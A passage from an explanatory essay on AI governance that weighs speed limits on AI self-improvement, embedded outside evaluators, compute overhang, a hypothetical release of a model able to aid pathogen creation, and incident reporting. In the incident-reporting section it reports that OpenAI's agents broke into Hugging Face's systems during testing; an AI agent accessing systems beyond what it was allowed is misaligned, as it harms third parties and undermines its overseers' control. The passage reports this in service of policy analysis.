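Amodei thinks governments could slow AI self-improvement from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" without giving up much strategic advantage. He compares this to Cold War treaties that limited the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he considers a speed limit harder to agree on than shared testing before release or a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Missiles are also easier to count than improvements in a training method, which can be a few lines of code on a company's private servers.

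Domestic verification looks more manageable. Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to what employees have, and Altman has said OpenAI will do the same. Amodei cites banking as the model, since supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Such evaluators could notice if a company moved computing power from a restricted project to another one. But to reassure rivals, they would need the right to publish what they found.

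A slowdown could also end in a rebound, though Heninger found hardly any in other technologies. The rule that leaves 5 per cent of computing power for ordinary research could build up a compute overhang. A company that returned to 50 per cent would immediately have ten times as much computing power for research, or twenty times as much if it had doubled its stock of chips during the slowdown. A government could reduce this danger by raising the research share in steps and testing new models at each one.

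Some critics care more about who sets the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is leading that competition and doubts that the industry should regulate itself. A shared speed limit might preserve the leader's position. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. At about the same time, Lehane wrote that OpenAI had supported independent audits in the Massachusetts bill. Both could be right if OpenAI backed a milder form of audit than the one it opposed.

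### A model that could help make a pathogen

Suppose a company finishes a model that is excellent at designing vaccines but could also guide a determined amateur through much of the work of making a dangerous virus. If the company releases it with safeguards, someone finds a way around them after 3 months. If the company withholds it, an open-weight model with the same ability appears after 6 months. A national system for screening DNA orders will take 18 months to set up, or 9 months if the government treats it as an emergency. People are exposed from the time attackers get the ability until screening is in place.

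| Decision | Attackers get the ability | Screening starts | Months exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release with safeguards | Month 3 | Month 18 | 15 |
| Withhold | Month 6 | Month 18 | 12 |
| Withhold, and open-weight progress halves | Month 12 | Month 18 | 6 |
| Release with safeguards and hurry screening | Month 3 | Month 9 | 6 |
| Withhold and hurry screening | Month 6 | Month 9 | 3 |

Slow adoption is almost useless against an attacker like this. Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on the later, practical steps of an attack. Besides screening, they suggest having trusted experts try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, to find gaps in the defences. They might accept a short delay to the release, but not permanent licensing.

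Those who think the gap is dangerous would release the model soon but block its dangerous answers about biology. They would worry more about a laboratory that kept the model private and used it to build a successor. Supporters of faster adoption would want hospitals and drug companies to start using it for vaccines as soon as possible.

Someone who favours restriction would give the model only to verified vaccine researchers for now, which would keep some of the medical benefit. A supporter of pacing would also stop training stronger models until screening was in place. If Pachocki is right, though, this pause could hold back the AI that defenders need to invent new protections.

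On these numbers, speeding up screening reduces exposure by nine months, and withholding the model reduces it by only three. Withholding the model for a few months still seems right, because a pandemic can't be undone and vaccine researchers could have access in the meantime. But if the government used those months only to argue about when to release the model, most of the exposure would remain. Faster screening would also help less if it missed many orders, or if attackers could make the DNA themselves. A California bill, AB 1864, addresses part of the risk that attackers make their own DNA by requiring makers of benchtop DNA machines, as well as companies that sell DNA, to follow federal screening standards. OpenAI endorsed the bill in September, after the legislature passed it.

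### Measures that both views support

DNA screening and paying for software repairs in schools and hospitals make sense under both views, so neither has to wait until we know whether the gap is good or bad. Both help whether dangerous abilities spread gradually or all at once, and whether an attacker used AI or a textbook.

Narayanan and Kapoor list transparency, audits and legal protection for outside safety research as measures that people on both sides already accept, though they had seen no concrete federal action on them. People who trust slow diffusion need the information these measures would provide to tell whether the limits on AI use still hold, while those who fear the internal-public gap need it to find out what AI companies are keeping private. Evaluators inside the companies could gather information for both groups without a risky model having to be released.

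Incident reporting also has broad appeal. Hugging Face detected the break-in by OpenAI's agents and reported it to the police days before OpenAI connected the break-in to its own tests. A smaller company might never have noticed. OpenAI now supports a requirement to promptly notify any organisation whose protected systems its models have broken into and materially accessed or altered during development or testing.

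The two sides are likely to stop agreeing when an evaluator finds something alarming. Lifland and colleagues would let the government stop a company whose estimated risk was too high, even before any harm had occurred. Narayanan and Kapoor demand a stronger justification for restrictions based on anticipated harm, and they want elected legislatures to decide through normal procedures rather than by emergency order. A legislature could settle in advance which findings justify a temporary halt, who can order it, and how quickly a court must review it.
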